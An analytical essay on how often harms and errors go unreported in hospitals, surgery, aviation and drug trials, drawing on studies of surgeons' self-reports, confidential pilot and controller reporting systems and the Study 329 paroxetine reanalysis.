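Fierce Healthcare reports that record reviews had flagged 54% of the captured harms in the newer study and real-time patient monitoring 40%. Without the harms found by record review, about 43 would remain, or 16% of the 266, barely above the 14% in 2012. That estimate is too low, since staff may have also entered many of those harms in an incident reporting system. In the older study, too, 16 of the 40 captured harms were first found through safety assessments or routine screening.

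Hospitals probably know about more harms than they used to, and finding them through record reviews and automatic alerts is an improvement. But there is little evidence that nurses and doctors have become more willing to report what they see.

In the 2012 study, staff had reported all five falls that caused injury but none of the 24 cases in which a patient received too much intravenous fluid. They had reported two of the 18 harms that ended in death or permanent disability. A fall is sudden and obvious, and hospitals train staff to report it, whereas fluid overload builds up gradually during ordinary care. Administrators thought that staff often looked for an error before filing a report, and so did not report harms that didn't seem to result from a mistake.

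### Innocent reasons and convenient definitions

Hardly any of the stated reasons suggest concealment. Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026) concludes that staff stay silent less from fear than because they have learned that reporting changes nothing. The low number of investigations makes this plausible, but the most common reason doesn't support it, because staff who don't think a patient has come to harm see nothing to report.

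The stated reasons are also weak evidence about motives. Few hospitals would tell a federal inspector that they had hidden a harm, and whoever answered in 2023 had to explain a decision made in 2018, probably by someone else. More importantly, a hospital can keep its count low without any employee hiding anything, if its managers write reporting rules that exclude most harms.

Hospitals have some reason to prefer such rules, because a low count can make a hospital look safe. In 2012 there was also little risk that anyone would check. Officials from the three organisations that accredited most hospitals told the inspector general that their inspectors were unlikely to examine how a hospital detected harm unless a problem was already known.

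Hospitals can also lose money by reporting harm. The HHS Office of Inspector General explains that Medicare cuts payments by 1% for the quarter of hospitals that score worst on certain infections and other complications. Medicare also refuses to pay extra for some conditions that patients develop in hospital. One hospital did not report a gut infection because staff believed the patient had arrived with it, but physicians found that it had developed more than three days after admission. The error favoured the hospital but may not have been deliberate. Hospitals can also lose money for failing to report infections at all.

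Hospitals may also have innocent reasons for narrow rules. TechTarget reports that they drew on various definitions from Medicare, the states and accreditation organisations, so some may have copied a list that was meant for the worst harms. And most of the unrecorded harms were missed before the hospital had to report anything to outsiders, when it has less to fear from a record. To tell whether hospitals use narrow definitions out of habit or because it suits them, researchers would need to see whether hospitals with more to lose write narrower ones, or whether definitions narrow after a new penalty comes in.

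### Common definitions

Under the inspector general's main recommendation, hospitals would no longer decide for themselves what counts as harm. Two federal agencies, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) and the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), would lead an effort to agree on common definitions and a classification of harm. According to BenefitsPRO (2025), the classification could include the most common harms as well as the serious ones that existing programmes track, and sort them by features such as severity and preventability.

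Both agencies agreed with the recommendation, but HHS OIG still listed it as open and unimplemented in 2026. CMS's next update was due in October 2026 and AHRQ's in February 2027. A separate recommendation, that CMS make inspectors prioritize the rule requiring hospitals to track and reduce harm, closed in November 2025 without being implemented.

AHRQ published common definitions in 2009, but hospitals did not have to use them. In response to the 2012 study, both agencies agreed to draw up a list of harms that staff might report.

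Common definitions would make hospitals easier to compare and would probably lead them to record more harms, but hospitals might still not report what they record. Infections already have detailed national criteria, yet hospitals reported only four of the nine recorded infections that Medicare required them to report.

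## Surgeons reporting their own complications

US hospitals were especially likely to miss harms from surgery, but it is unclear from the inspector general's figures whether surgeons were protecting their reputations or sincerely saw the harms as part of the treatment. Studies of surgeons' own reports provide better evidence on this question, because in some a second person checked the same patients or operations.

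### Strokes after neck-artery surgery

Clearing a narrowed neck artery (a carotid endarterectomy) is worthwhile only if it prevents more strokes than it causes, so patients need to know how often it causes one. In 1996 Rothwell and colleagues pooled 51 studies of patients whose narrowed artery had already produced symptoms. They found that 5.6% had a stroke or died, but the rate depended heavily on who counted the strokes and deaths.

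Bond, Rerkasem and colleagues, in *Time trends in the published risks of stroke and death*, repeated the exercise for studies published from 1994 to 2001 and compared these studies with two large randomised trials of the operation.

| Source of the figure | Stroke or death | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier review: a single author, from a surgery department | 2.3% | 1.8 to 2.7 |
| Earlier review: a neurologist examined patients afterwards | 7.7% | 5.0 to 10.2 |
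| Later review: surgeons were the only authors | 4.2% | 2.9 to 5.5 |
| Later review: neurologists took part | 6.5% | 4.3 to 8.7 |
| The two trials | 7.0% | 6.2 to 8.0 |

The gap is smaller in the later review, but the two reviews grouped studies differently, so this doesn't mean that surgeons had become more candid. The 2.3% comes from surgeons who published alone, and the 4.2% from any study without a neurologist, including those by teams of surgeons. Chance could explain the difference between the later review's two groups of studies, because their intervals overlap, but it is very unlikely to explain the difference between the surgeons' 4.2% and the trials' 7.0%.

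These differences affected medical advice. Some surgeons argued in the 1990s that better technique had made the operation safer, so more patients should have it. When Bond and colleagues compared studies with similar involvement of neurologists, they found no fall in the published risk between 1985 and 2001.

### Sicker patients, better surgeons and mild strokes

The two reviews compare different groups of patients, so the gap may not come from the reporting. Perhaps the hospitals that involved neurologists treated sicker people. *Clinical and angiographic predictors of stroke and death from carotid endarterectomy* (Rothwell, Slattery and Warlow, 1997) examined 14 patient characteristics. Peripheral vascular disease (narrowed arteries elsewhere in the body, usually the legs) raised the risk most, multiplying the odds of a stroke or death by about 2.2. Even if every patient in the neurologists'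 studies had this disease and none of the lone surgeons' patients did, the disease would raise the risk from 2.3% to only 4.9%.

Real groups of patients differ much less than that. If a characteristic doubled the risk, and half of one group had it compared with a quarter of the other, the first group's risk would be a fifth higher, or about 2.8% instead of 2.3%. The first group would need many such differences, all raising its risk, to reach 7.7%.

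Better surgeons may also be more likely to publish, since a surgeon with poor results has little reason to write them up. This selective reporting could make the published complication rate too low even if every published figure were accurate.

Deaths offer a partial test, because they are much harder to overlook than strokes. Bond and colleagues found that patients in the two trials were less likely to die than patients in the other studies. Worse surgeons or sicker patients should have led to more deaths in the trials, so it is more likely that the trials recorded more strokes because their investigators checked for them properly. The test isn't conclusive, because a trial that turned away people with weak hearts could have fewer deaths without fewer strokes. It is also weak evidence about the lone surgeons in the earlier review, and I expect selective publication explains part of their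 2.3%.

Neither explanation can apply when both counts cover the same patients. According to MDedge's *Strokes pop up post aortic valve surgery*, neurologists at two Pennsylvania hospitals examined 196 patients before heart-valve surgery and again one, three and seven days after it. They found strokes in 34. The national database where heart surgeons report their results listed strokes in only 13 of the 196, so it captured at most 38% of the cases the neurologists found.

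Most of the strokes were mild, so a surgeon without a neurologist's training could easily have missed some. But the neurologists told the clinical team whenever they suspected a stroke, so failure to notice can't explain most of the gap. About a quarter of the patients with unreported strokes scored 9 or more on a standard severity scale, compared with a median of 3 for all the strokes. The study used a broad definition of stroke, which included symptoms that passed within a day if there was evidence of lasting damage, so some of the missing cases may not have met the database's own criteria.

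The neurologists' count may also be incomplete. Brain scans of 112 patients without a stroke showed small areas of dead tissue in more than half. These areas were not associated with deaths or longer hospital stays, so whether they count as harm depends on how harm is defined.

### When looking harder makes results worse

European guidelines recommend that a neurologist examine every patient after a neck-artery procedure. In *Determinants of Pre- and Post-Procedural Neurological Assessment, and Outcome of Carotid Endarterectomy*, Kallmayer, Knappich and colleagues (2024) found that 37% of the 228,133 patients in Germany's compulsory register between 2012 and 2018 did not have this examination. Doctors reported a stroke or death in 3.7% of the patients whom a neurologist examined afterwards and 1.1% of the others.

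A patient who wakes up unable to move an arm is very likely to see a neurologist, so the stroke often causes the examination. The difference between the groups therefore doesn't show that doctors missed two-thirds of the strokes in the second group. Kallmayer and colleagues also cite a register of patients who had a stent put in the artery. The rates there were 3.5% when a neurologist examined the patient both before and after the procedure, and 1.3% when the doctor who did the procedure made the assessment. This comparison is less affected by the same problem, because an examination beforehand suggests that the neurologist's involvement was planned.

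Self-reports can also shape the standards that doctors have to meet. Guideline writers used the German register's data, which the treating doctors supply, when they lowered the highest acceptable rate of stroke or death from 3% to 2% for patients without symptoms and from 6% to 4% for those with symptoms. Among patients without symptoms who had the artery surgically cleared, the reported rate was 2.2% when a neurologist examined them afterwards and 0.6% when none did. A hospital that examines everyone carefully may therefore appear to fail a standard that a less careful hospital passes.

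### Injuries during abdominal operations

In *Are surgeons reluctant to accurately report intraoperative adverse events?*, Peponis, Baekgaard and colleagues (2018) studied 1,989 abdominal operations at a teaching hospital. At the end of each, they gave the surgeon a definition of an adverse event and asked whether one had occurred. Reviewers who did not know the surgeons' answers then read the operative notes, the account of the operation in the patient's record.

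Surgeons reported an event in 7.5% of operations, and the reviewers found one in 21.0%. The two percentages have different bases, because surgeons answered the question for only 71.9% of operations, or about 1,430. Their 107 reports are 7.5% of those. The reviewers' 417 events are 21.0% of all 1,989 operations, and surgeons had answered for about 291 of the 417. A fair comparison uses only the operations for which surgeons answered:

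| | Event in the notes | No event in the notes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon reported an event | 81 | 26 | 107 |
| Surgeon reported none | 210 | unknown | |
| Total | 291 | | |

The surgeons reported 81 (28%) of the 291 events recorded in the notes. The notes omitted 26 events that the surgeons reported.

The capture-recapture method estimates how many events appear in neither source. If surgeons also reported 28% of the events that were missing from the notes, their 26 reports of such events represent about 93 events, of which 67 appear in neither source. The total is then 291 + 93 = 384, so something went wrong in about 27% of the 1,430 operations.

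The estimate of 384 assumes the two sources are independent. It is probably too low, because severe events tend to appear in both. It could instead be too high if surgeons told the researchers about events they preferred to keep out of the patient's record, but that effect is probably smaller, given how strongly reporting depended on severity.

Surgeons reported 13.2% of the mildest events (class I), 35.3% of class II, 36.8% of class III and 55.6% of class IV. If these rates count unanswered questions as unreported events, the true rates are around two-fifths higher, but they still rise with severity. Only about 59 of the 417 events were more severe than class II, so the percentages for classes III and IV are rough.

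The surgeon or an assistant normally writes the operative notes. So in most of the 210 operations where the notes described an event but the surgeon reported none, someone on the surgical team had noticed the injury and written it down. Concealment is an unlikely explanation, because a surgeon who wanted to hide an injury would hardly leave it in the patient's record. Peponis and colleagues suggest that surgeons lacked a clear definition or did not think the events clinically important. Every surgeon had just received a general definition, so a definition of that kind is evidently not enough to make people agree on what counts.

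Researchers don't agree on what counts as an adverse event either. *Adverse Events in the Operating Room* (Jung, Elfassy and colleagues, 2019) found 22 definitions in 47 studies. It also found higher rates of adverse events in studies that placed an observer in the operating room, another sign that notes alone miss events.

Fear may still keep some events out of both sources. In a survey of surgeons at three Boston teaching hospitals, described by OR Manager, the most common barriers to reporting were fear of litigation (50%) and the lack of a standard reporting system (49%). Fewer than half of the surgeons replied, and those with more to hide may have been less willing to answer.

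### A secret audit and an open one

Dindo, Hahnloser and Clavien (2010), in *Quality Assessment in Surgery*, tested whether doctors report more when they know someone is checking. At their hospital in Zurich, residents (doctors training as surgeons) recorded complications in a database. For three months, a specially trained nurse secretly checked their entries. The researchers then showed each resident their results, held a compulsory course and named someone to contact with questions. The nurse checked for another three months, and this time the residents knew.

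| Severity of the complication | Recorded during the secret audit | Recorded during the open audit |
|---|---|---|
| Needed no special treatment | 7 of 117 (6%) | 26 of 245 (11%) |
| Needed drugs | 26 of 56 (46%) | 27 of 65 (42%) |
| Needed surgery or another procedure | 9 of 31 (29%) | 16 of 30 (53%) |
| Life-threatening or fatal | 0 of 2 | 6 of 7 (86%) |
| All | 42 of 206 (20%) | 75 of 347 (22%) |

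Dindo and colleagues concluded that recording had not improved, and the overall figures in the table support them. But the nurse found many more trivial complications per patient in the second period, and residents seldom recorded those, which lowered the overall share recorded. Among complications that required a procedure or were worse, residents recorded 9 of 33 in the first period and 22 of 37 in the second. Chance would not usually produce so large a rise, but this grouping was chosen after seeing the results, so it deserves some suspicion. When complications that needed drugs are included, as in the researchers' own analysis, the share recorded rose from 39% to 48%, which could easily be chance.

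Even if the improvement in serious cases is real, the open audit may not have caused it, because the course and the individual feedback came at the same time. After these changes, residents still left out more than three-quarters of the complications.

Lack of skill is a poor explanation for the complications that residents failed to record. They gave the correct severity grade to 97% of the complications they did record, and those with more than three years' training did no better than the others. Deliberate concealment doesn't fit well either, since a nurse was going to find the complications anyway. Residents also tended to understate how ill their patients had been before surgery. The understatement was small, but it looks more like neglect than self-protection, because sicker patients would have helped to excuse a surgical department's complications.

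Dindo and colleagues mostly blame incomplete records on workload and a lack of incentives. Recording takes time, Swiss residents could work no more than 50 hours a week, and information got lost in handovers between doctors. Nobody rewarded complete records or punished gaps. The researchers also suggest that self-interest may play a part, since surgeons may dislike paperwork that exposes their own complication rates.

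However, the audit was a weak test of how having something to lose affects residents' reporting. It made gaps more likely to be discovered but attached no penalty to them, so residents who left out a complication still had little to lose. We don't know how they would respond if their pay or their time in the operating room depended on accurate records.

The researchers propose having someone else record complications. In a large US programme, trained nurses collect the data, and Dindo and colleagues cite an error rate below 1% for major complications in an audited database of this type. But taking part in the programme cost a hospital about $100,000 a year.

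### Routine reporting in a Dutch hospital

Surgeons' reports can be much more complete than those in Zurich. Marang-van de Mheen, Van Hanegem and Kievit compared surgeons' reports with patient records for 149 admissions to a university hospital in Leiden (*Effectiveness of routine reporting to identify minor and serious adverse outcomes*, 2005). They deliberately included many high-risk patients. The research assistant who read the records did not see the surgeons' reports.

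| | Surgeons' reports | Record review | In both | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 143 | 209 | 83 | 269 |
| Serious | 95 | 89 | 72 | 112 |
| All | 238 | 298 | 155 | 381 |

Surgeons reported fewer minor complications than the assistant found. They reported a slightly higher number of serious ones, but that difference was not statistically significant. The surgeons reported 40% of the minor complications in the records and 81% of the serious ones.

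Differences in severity can also distort a two-source estimate. With these figures, treating all complications alike gives a total of 238 × 298 ÷ 155, or about 458. Estimating minor and serious complications separately gives 360 and 117, or 477 together, so combining them lowers the estimate by about 4%. Each group probably contains further differences that the split does not remove.

Dutch surgeons had to report any unintended outcome that needed treatment or did permanent damage, even if it was a known risk or no one had made a mistake. Many of the harms that US hospitals dismissed as known complications would have counted. The Leiden department also encouraged staff to report minor complications and did not punish them for doing so.

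Two of the three researchers were affiliated with the Dutch surgeons' association, which helped pay for the study. These ties may have influenced their conclusion that routine reporting is the best overall method, but the blinded review protects the counts from such bias.

Both hospitals discussed complications at a weekly meeting, but Leiden also checked every week that each patient's form was present and complete. That check would catch the forgotten entries that seem to have been common in Zurich. Differences in patients and definitions may also partly explain why Leiden did better.

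## Pilots and air traffic controllers reporting their errors under legal protection

The Zurich audit could not show how penalties affect reporting. Aviation is better suited to studying this because pilots and air traffic controllers can lose their licences over a mistake, and governments have at various times promised not to punish those who report one, or withdrawn that promise.

The American promise followed the crash of a TWA airliner, which hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington on 1 December 1974, killing 92 people. According to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same instruction from air traffic control six weeks earlier and barely missed the mountain. Their airline warned its own crews, but nobody told the other airlines.

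### How the American system works

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates US aviation and runs air traffic control. It started a reporting programme in 1975, but most aviation organisations opposed it because they distrusted an agency that could punish their members. The FAA then asked the space agency NASA to act as an "honest broker" and receive the reports instead (Eisenbraun, 1980, *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*). The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976 and still operates. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the system's rules.

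A pilot, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA a report with an identification strip that carries the reporter's name. NASA staff first check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. They forward reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, with the names included, and send copies to the FAA. With any other report, an analyst may contact the reporter for more detail. The staff then stamp the strip with the date, return it to the reporter and keep no copy. They also delete everything else that could identify the people involved and put the rest in a database.

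The FAA may not use the report, or anything derived from it, to punish anyone, except in cases of crimes and accidents. That rule doesn't protect a pilot whose mistake a controller also saw, so the FAA also waives the reporter's penalty when it learns of a violation from another source. The pilot shows the stamped strip as proof of having reported, and the FAA imposes no fine or licence suspension, though it may still record the violation.

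The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The reporter must also have sent the report within 10 days of the violation or of learning about it. Anyone whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years gets no waiver, so most people can use it only once in that time.

A pilot gains most from the waiver when somebody else may have noticed the mistake. If nobody did, the FAA has no penalty to waive, and the pilot is just as safe not reporting it. The reports may therefore overrepresent errors that other people noticed. In 1979 the head of the FAA complained that one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation.

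### Reports before and after a change in protection

The FAA had first tried immunity in January 1968, when it promised to take no action against anyone involved in a reported near-collision. Its *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968) explained that many incidents probably went unreported because people feared punishment. The offer was meant to last a year, but at the end of 1968 the FAA called the reporting successful and extended the offer through 1969 (*Near Midair Collision Reporting*, 1968). It then extended the offer for two more years (*Near Midair Collision Reporting*, 1969). Immunity ended on 31 December 1971, although the FAA still encouraged people to report and promised to respond constructively (*Near Midair Collision Reporting*, 1972).

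Eisenbraun writes that the number of reports then "fell dramatically" and that the FAA abandoned the programme because it received too few to be useful. This is weak evidence, because Eisenbraun gives no counts and relies on a 1979 congressional hearing at which aviation groups were defending immunity. Eisenbraun also writes that the immunity ended after about a year, but FAA documents show that it lasted four.

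When NASA took over receiving the reports from the FAA in 1976, their number rose about tenfold, according to testimony that Eisenbraun cites. Billings, who managed the project, recorded that NASA received 1,464 reports in the first quarter. The FAA seems to have offered to waive penalties in 1975 too, so the rise probably had more to do with who received the reports than with the waiver. Aviation organisations also began to urge their members to take part once NASA was involved.

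*Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by an official of the Danish aviation regulator, reports that a freedom of information law forced the regulator to reveal the contents of incident reports in 1997. The regulator received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996. People who reported incidents had already risked prosecution, so the new deterrent was presumably publicity. Accident investigators also stopped giving the regulator supplementary information, which may explain part of the fall.

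Denmark's parliament passed a law in 2001 that protects people who report their errors within 72 hours. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) lists accidents, sabotage, gross negligence and substance abuse as exceptions. Employers may still retrain reporters or remove them from duty for safety reasons. Anyone who reveals a reporter's identity commits an offence.

In the first year of the new system, Danish controllers filed between 40 and 50 reports of lost separation, meaning that two aircraft came closer together than the rules allow. That was about three times the 15 they filed the year before, according to GAIN's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by an international network of airlines, regulators and unions. Total reports rose from 15 to 980, but the new system also covers lesser events, such as equipment failures and departures from procedure.

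Immunity alone can't explain that, because the same law made reporting compulsory and allowed fines for failing to report. The company that runs Danish air traffic control also briefed its controllers, let them report electronically and hired investigators who told them the outcome of their reports. Pilots, who had previously reported voluntarily, came under the same law, and their reports rose by more than 75%, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (ICAO, 2003), which Denmark presented to an international conference.

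The increase lasted. Denmark received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002, and Christensen gives an average of about 3,700 a year up to March 2007. In 2003 the European Union told its member states to set up mandatory, confidential and non-punitive reporting.

Reporting also fell in the Netherlands after prosecutors charged three controllers over a 1998 incident in which an airliner had to abort its takeoff from Amsterdam because another was being towed across the runway. The court imposed no punishment, but the journalist Julian Moxon cites a 50% drop in reports, which the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol blamed on the prosecution. Dekker and Laursen describe a consensus that protection increases reporting and the threat of exposure reduces it. Their evidence includes the Danish experience, so their review does not independently confirm it.

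American air traffic controllers work for the FAA, which also regulates them. In July 2008 the FAA gave them their own non-punitive reporting programme. Between 2001 and 2011 controllers never sent NASA more than 1,689 reports directly in a year, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, but in 2010 they filed 8,474 through the new programme. Rosenkrans (2012) adds that officials of the NASA system found these reports more candid and detailed than earlier ones.

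The official count of controllers' errors rose too, from 1,234 in the 2009 financial year to 1,887 in 2010. The FAA attributed the rise mostly to better reporting, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general in *Report on FAA's Air Traffic Safety Action Program* (2012). The FAA had also stopped naming controllers in error reports in July 2009, though people at their own facility still knew who they were, according to AINonline's *FAA Changes Controller Error Reporting* (2009). But about a quarter of controllers were in training around that time, according to HeraldNet's *Reported errors double in air traffic control*. Trainees may make more mistakes, so better reporting may not explain the whole rise.

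### The missing denominator

A capture rate requires the total number of errors, and voluntary reports don't provide it. Suppose that Danish controllers reported 45 losses of separation in the first year of the new system and that the true number was the same as the year before:

| True losses of separation each year | Share reported before the law (15) | Share reported after it (45) |
|---|---|---|
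| 45 | 33% | 100% |
| 150 | 10% | 30% |
| 1,500 | 1% | 3% |

The reports are consistent with every row of the table, so the law may have made reporting complete or barely improved it. But before the law, controllers reported at most about a third of losses of separation, unless these losses later became more common or several controllers reported the same one.

Radar shows how close two aircraft came, and flight recorders log altitude and speed, whether or not anybody files a report. Researchers could use these records to count some errors and match them with the reports one by one, as Christiaans-Dingelhoff and colleagues did with patient records in Dutch hospitals. This would work for a missed altitude but not for a misheard instruction that the pilot corrected in time.

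The FAA's enforcement files from the 1970s give a rough estimate of how often people reported incidents. Under the rules of the time, the FAA had to ask NASA whether anyone had reported an incident before it could punish the people involved. Of about 3,300 queries in 1978, only 175 (about 5%) matched a report, according to testimony that Eisenbraun cites.

The capture rate was higher for airline pilots. The FAA completed 324 cases against them in 1976 and 1977 and said that immunity had blocked another 116. If all the blocked cases had been reported, the capture rate was 116 out of 440, or 26%. Congressman John Burton, who led the hearings, found that about 28% of blocked cases had lapsed only because the FAA did not or could not ask NASA in time. Counting that share of the 116 as unreported lowers the rate to 19%.

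Immunity may have produced thousands of reports, but they did not include most of the violations the FAA was looking into. These figures all concern violations that the FAA already suspected, where a reporter had the most to gain from the waiver. The share of errors reported could be even lower when nobody else saw them. However, some of the 1978 queries may have concerned deliberate violations, which the waiver did not cover, and few people other than professional pilots and controllers knew the system well.

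### Near-collisions that the FAA did not count

Reports can also go missing after pilots send them. In 1981 the US government fired about three-quarters of its air traffic controllers for striking. The FAA later cited a fall in near-collision reports as a sign that flying was at least as safe as before. Glen Moore's *Aviation Safety* (1987), a briefing for Congress, describes how a consumer group obtained the original reports from three of the FAA's nine regions and found many that had never reached the database.

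The FAA then raised its count for 1983 from 286 to 475 and for 1984 from 299 to 589, so the first counts had included 60% and 51% of the reports. Pilots had in fact reported more near-collisions every year since 1982. The database had included only reports that inspectors had investigated, and some reports had never reached headquarters or an inspector. The omissions could have been ordinary disorganisation, but the FAA was using the count to defend how it ran air traffic control, so it had little reason to look for missing reports.

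Even a complete database would have been a poor measure of danger. Pilots decided for themselves what counted as a near-collision, with no minimum distance, and the FAA found no correlation between these reports and actual collisions. *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions (NMAC) by Degree of Hazard*, a table of official statistics, shows that reports fell from 758 in 1985 to 102 in 2011, which may mean that flying became much safer or that pilots reported less.

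### What immunity costs

In 1979 Langhorne Bond, then head of the FAA, proposed abolishing the waiver while keeping reporters anonymous. "Freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability is quite another," Bond argued. At the time, one report protected everybody involved in an incident, even one that had happened in full public view. Bond also said the FAA learned almost nothing new from the reports.

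Pilots' and controllers' organisations replied that without immunity much of the information would not exist. About 70% of the reports described human error, and a NASA official testified that people often revealed mistakes they had told nobody else about. Some reports led to changes. On a moonless night at Las Vegas, a controller cleared an aircraft to descend to 3,500 feet, then guided the pilot towards ground where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. It was the second such report NASA had received. NASA alerted the FAA, which changed its procedures.

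This reply works better for the ban on using reports as evidence than for the waiver of penalties. The FAA loses little by not using reports as evidence if people would not have written them otherwise. Under the waiver, however, it gives up penalties for violations that it discovered by other means. The waiver's defenders have to show that the extra reports are worth more than those penalties. Bond's 116 blocked cases over two years are a modest loss if the waiver produced even a small part of the more than 5,000 reports that NASA received each year.

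The two sides compromised on a narrower waiver, which protects only people who file a report themselves, excludes those with a recent violation, and lets the FAA finish its investigation. Reporting did not collapse, and *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) puts the number at about 32,000 reports a year by then. However, Eisenbraun had predicted that the change would produce more reports about each incident, since everyone involved now needed to file their own. Air traffic was also growing. The increase is therefore good evidence that the system survived the change, but it doesn't reliably show that more incidents were reported.

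The psychologist James Reason, in a foreword to the GAIN guide, objects to "no-blame" systems because they fail to confront people who wilfully, and often repeatedly, behave dangerously. He estimates that only around 10% of the actions that contribute to bad events deserve blame, so an organisation can punish those and still promise nearly everyone else protection. But people who have acted recklessly still have a strong reason not to report it.

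As in hospitals, a report does not always lead to action in time. A 2025 CNN review, carried by the Saudi Gazette, found that controllers responsible for Newark airport had warned repeatedly about failing communications months before the failures caused widespread delays and cancellations. One controller had written the previous August that only luck had prevented a mid-air collision.

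## Drug companies reporting harms in their own trials

Drug companies have stronger evidence about harms than surgeons who publish their own results. Those surgeons usually have no comparison group, so readers can't tell which harms would have happened without the operation. In a randomised drug trial, chance decides who takes the drug and who takes a placebo (a dummy pill), so if clearly more people in the drug group come to harm, the drug is the likely cause. But the company that hopes to sell the drug often pays for the trial, and its staff process the records before anyone outside sees them.

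### From the patient to the published table

Outsiders have closely examined the records of Study 329, in which SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), tested the antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil or Seroxat, in 275 adolescents with major depression. For eight weeks, 93 took paroxetine, 95 took the older antidepressant imipramine and 87 took a placebo. Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015), in *Restoring Study 329*, traced how reports of side effects got from the patients to the published article.

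Doctors asked the patients an open question, such as whether they had felt different in any way since starting the treatment. This avoids suggesting symptoms to patients, but a teenager who is ashamed of a suicidal thought may not mention it. The doctors described each problem in their own words on a case report form. Company staff copied these words into a list, replaced them with standard terms from a coding dictionary and grouped the terms by part of the body. They then summarised the results in a clinical study report, the detailed account of a trial that companies give to regulators. The results reached a journal only after these steps.

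| Stage | Who decides | What they have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Patient | Whether a problem is worth mentioning |
| Case report form | Doctor | Whether it is a side effect, how severe it is and whether the drug caused it |
| Company's list | Company staff | Which standard term fits the doctor's words |
| Clinical study report | Company | How to group the terms and which weeks to count |
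| Journal article | Authors, often with the company | Which side effects to print |

Doctors in drug trials fail to record many of the side effects that patients report. *Symptomatic Toxicities Experienced During Anticancer Treatment* (Di Maio, Gallo and colleagues, 2015) compared patients' questionnaires with doctors' records of six side effects, including nausea, diarrhoea and hair loss, in three cancer trials with 1,090 patients. Depending on the side effect, doctors had failed to record it for 41% to 74% of the patients who reported it. Even among patients who said they had suffered "very much", doctors had failed to record it for 13% to 50%.

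Doctors who treat cancer expect nausea and may see little point in recording a mild case. If they miss the same share of cases in the drug and placebo groups, the trial still shows how many times more common nausea is on the drug, but it understates the number of extra cases. Suppose 20% of patients on the drug and 10% on the placebo get sick, and doctors record half of the cases. The recorded rates are 10% and 5%, so the drug still appears to double the risk, but it appears to make 5 extra patients sick in every 100 instead of 10. A rare side effect may be recorded too seldom for anyone to notice it.

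### Three counts of suicidal patients

The journal article about Study 329, Keller (2001), described paroxetine as "generally well tolerated" and most side effects as not serious. Le Noury and colleagues reanalysed the trial using the company's clinical study report. After negotiation, GSK also let them view about 77,000 pages of case report forms, one page at a time, through a remote connection. They checked the forms of only 93 of the 275 patients, which took about a thousand hours.

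These are the numbers of patients with suicidal thoughts or behaviour, or who harmed themselves:

| Source | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal article, 2001 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's clinical study report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Reanalysis, 2015 | 11 | 4 | 2 |

If the reanalysis is right, the article reported 5 of the 11 suicidal patients on paroxetine (45%) and 1 of the 2 on the placebo (50%). Because these percentages are so close, the relative risk is nearly the same in the article and the reanalysis. In both, patients on paroxetine were about five times as likely to be suicidal as those on the placebo.

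However, the higher counts make chance a less plausible explanation. A standard statistical test (Fisher's exact test) comparing paroxetine with placebo gives p = 0.21 for the article's counts, 0.07 for the company's report and 0.02 for the reanalysis. Only the last is statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. That result depends on a few judgements. Le Noury and colleagues name three patients whom others might classify differently. If all three were on paroxetine and their cases were not counted, p would rise to 0.10.

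### How labels hid the harm

Most readers of the 2001 article would not have noticed even the five cases, because its table of side effects has no entry for suicidal thoughts or behaviour. The table instead lists "emotional lability", a term for unstable moods, in six patients on paroxetine and one on the placebo. The text mentions "suicidal ideation/gestures" in brackets, as an example of emotional lability.

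The label came from the company's own coding dictionary. In a blog post, Healy, one of the reanalysts, writes that the doctors who interviewed the adolescents had recorded suicidal thoughts and behaviour, and that company staff replaced their words. The reanalysts used MedDRA, now the international standard dictionary, which has separate terms for suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts. In *Study 329* (2015), Healy asks whether the company's dictionary required the vaguer term or offered another. The dictionary is no longer available, so it is hard to tell whether the staff were following a convention or avoiding an awkward word.

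Grouping side effects also made the difference between paroxetine and the placebo look smaller. The article listed 115 "nervous system" side effects on paroxetine and 65 on the placebo, a ratio of 1.8. But 54 of the 115 and 50 of the 65 were headaches or dizziness, which were common in both groups. Without these, there were 61 on paroxetine and 15 on the placebo, a ratio of about four. The company's report had counted headaches under "body as a whole", so someone moved them to "nervous system" before publication.

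The article listed a side effect only if at least 5% of patients in one of the groups had it. In a group of 93, that means at least five patients. Suppose 12 of the 93 became agitated, and coders recorded three as agitated, three as anxious, three as nervous and three as overactive. Agitation would have affected 13% of the group, but each label would fall below 5%, so the table would omit all 12 cases.

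Doctors' opinions about what caused the side effects further obscured the harm. The article reported serious side effects in 11 patients on paroxetine and two on the placebo. (These 11 are not the same group as the 11 suicidal patients in the reanalysis.) Ten of the 11 had psychiatric problems, but the doctors attributed only the other patient's headache to paroxetine. Keller concluded that the cause could not be established conclusively.

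A randomised trial lets readers judge the cause without relying on such opinions. If paroxetine were no more dangerous than the placebo, a gap as large as 11 to two would occur only about one time in 50. Anyone who compares dozens of side effects will find a few such gaps by chance, but serious harm is one of the first things a reader would want to compare. The published figures were therefore more alarming than the article's conclusion.

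The number of harms also depends on how long researchers keep counting, because a drug can cause harm when people stop taking it. Patients reduced their dose gradually at the end of treatment, and the 2001 article did not analyse this period separately. The reanalysis found 15 psychiatric side effects among 19 patients coming off paroxetine and one among nine coming off the placebo. These groups are too small for a reliable estimate.

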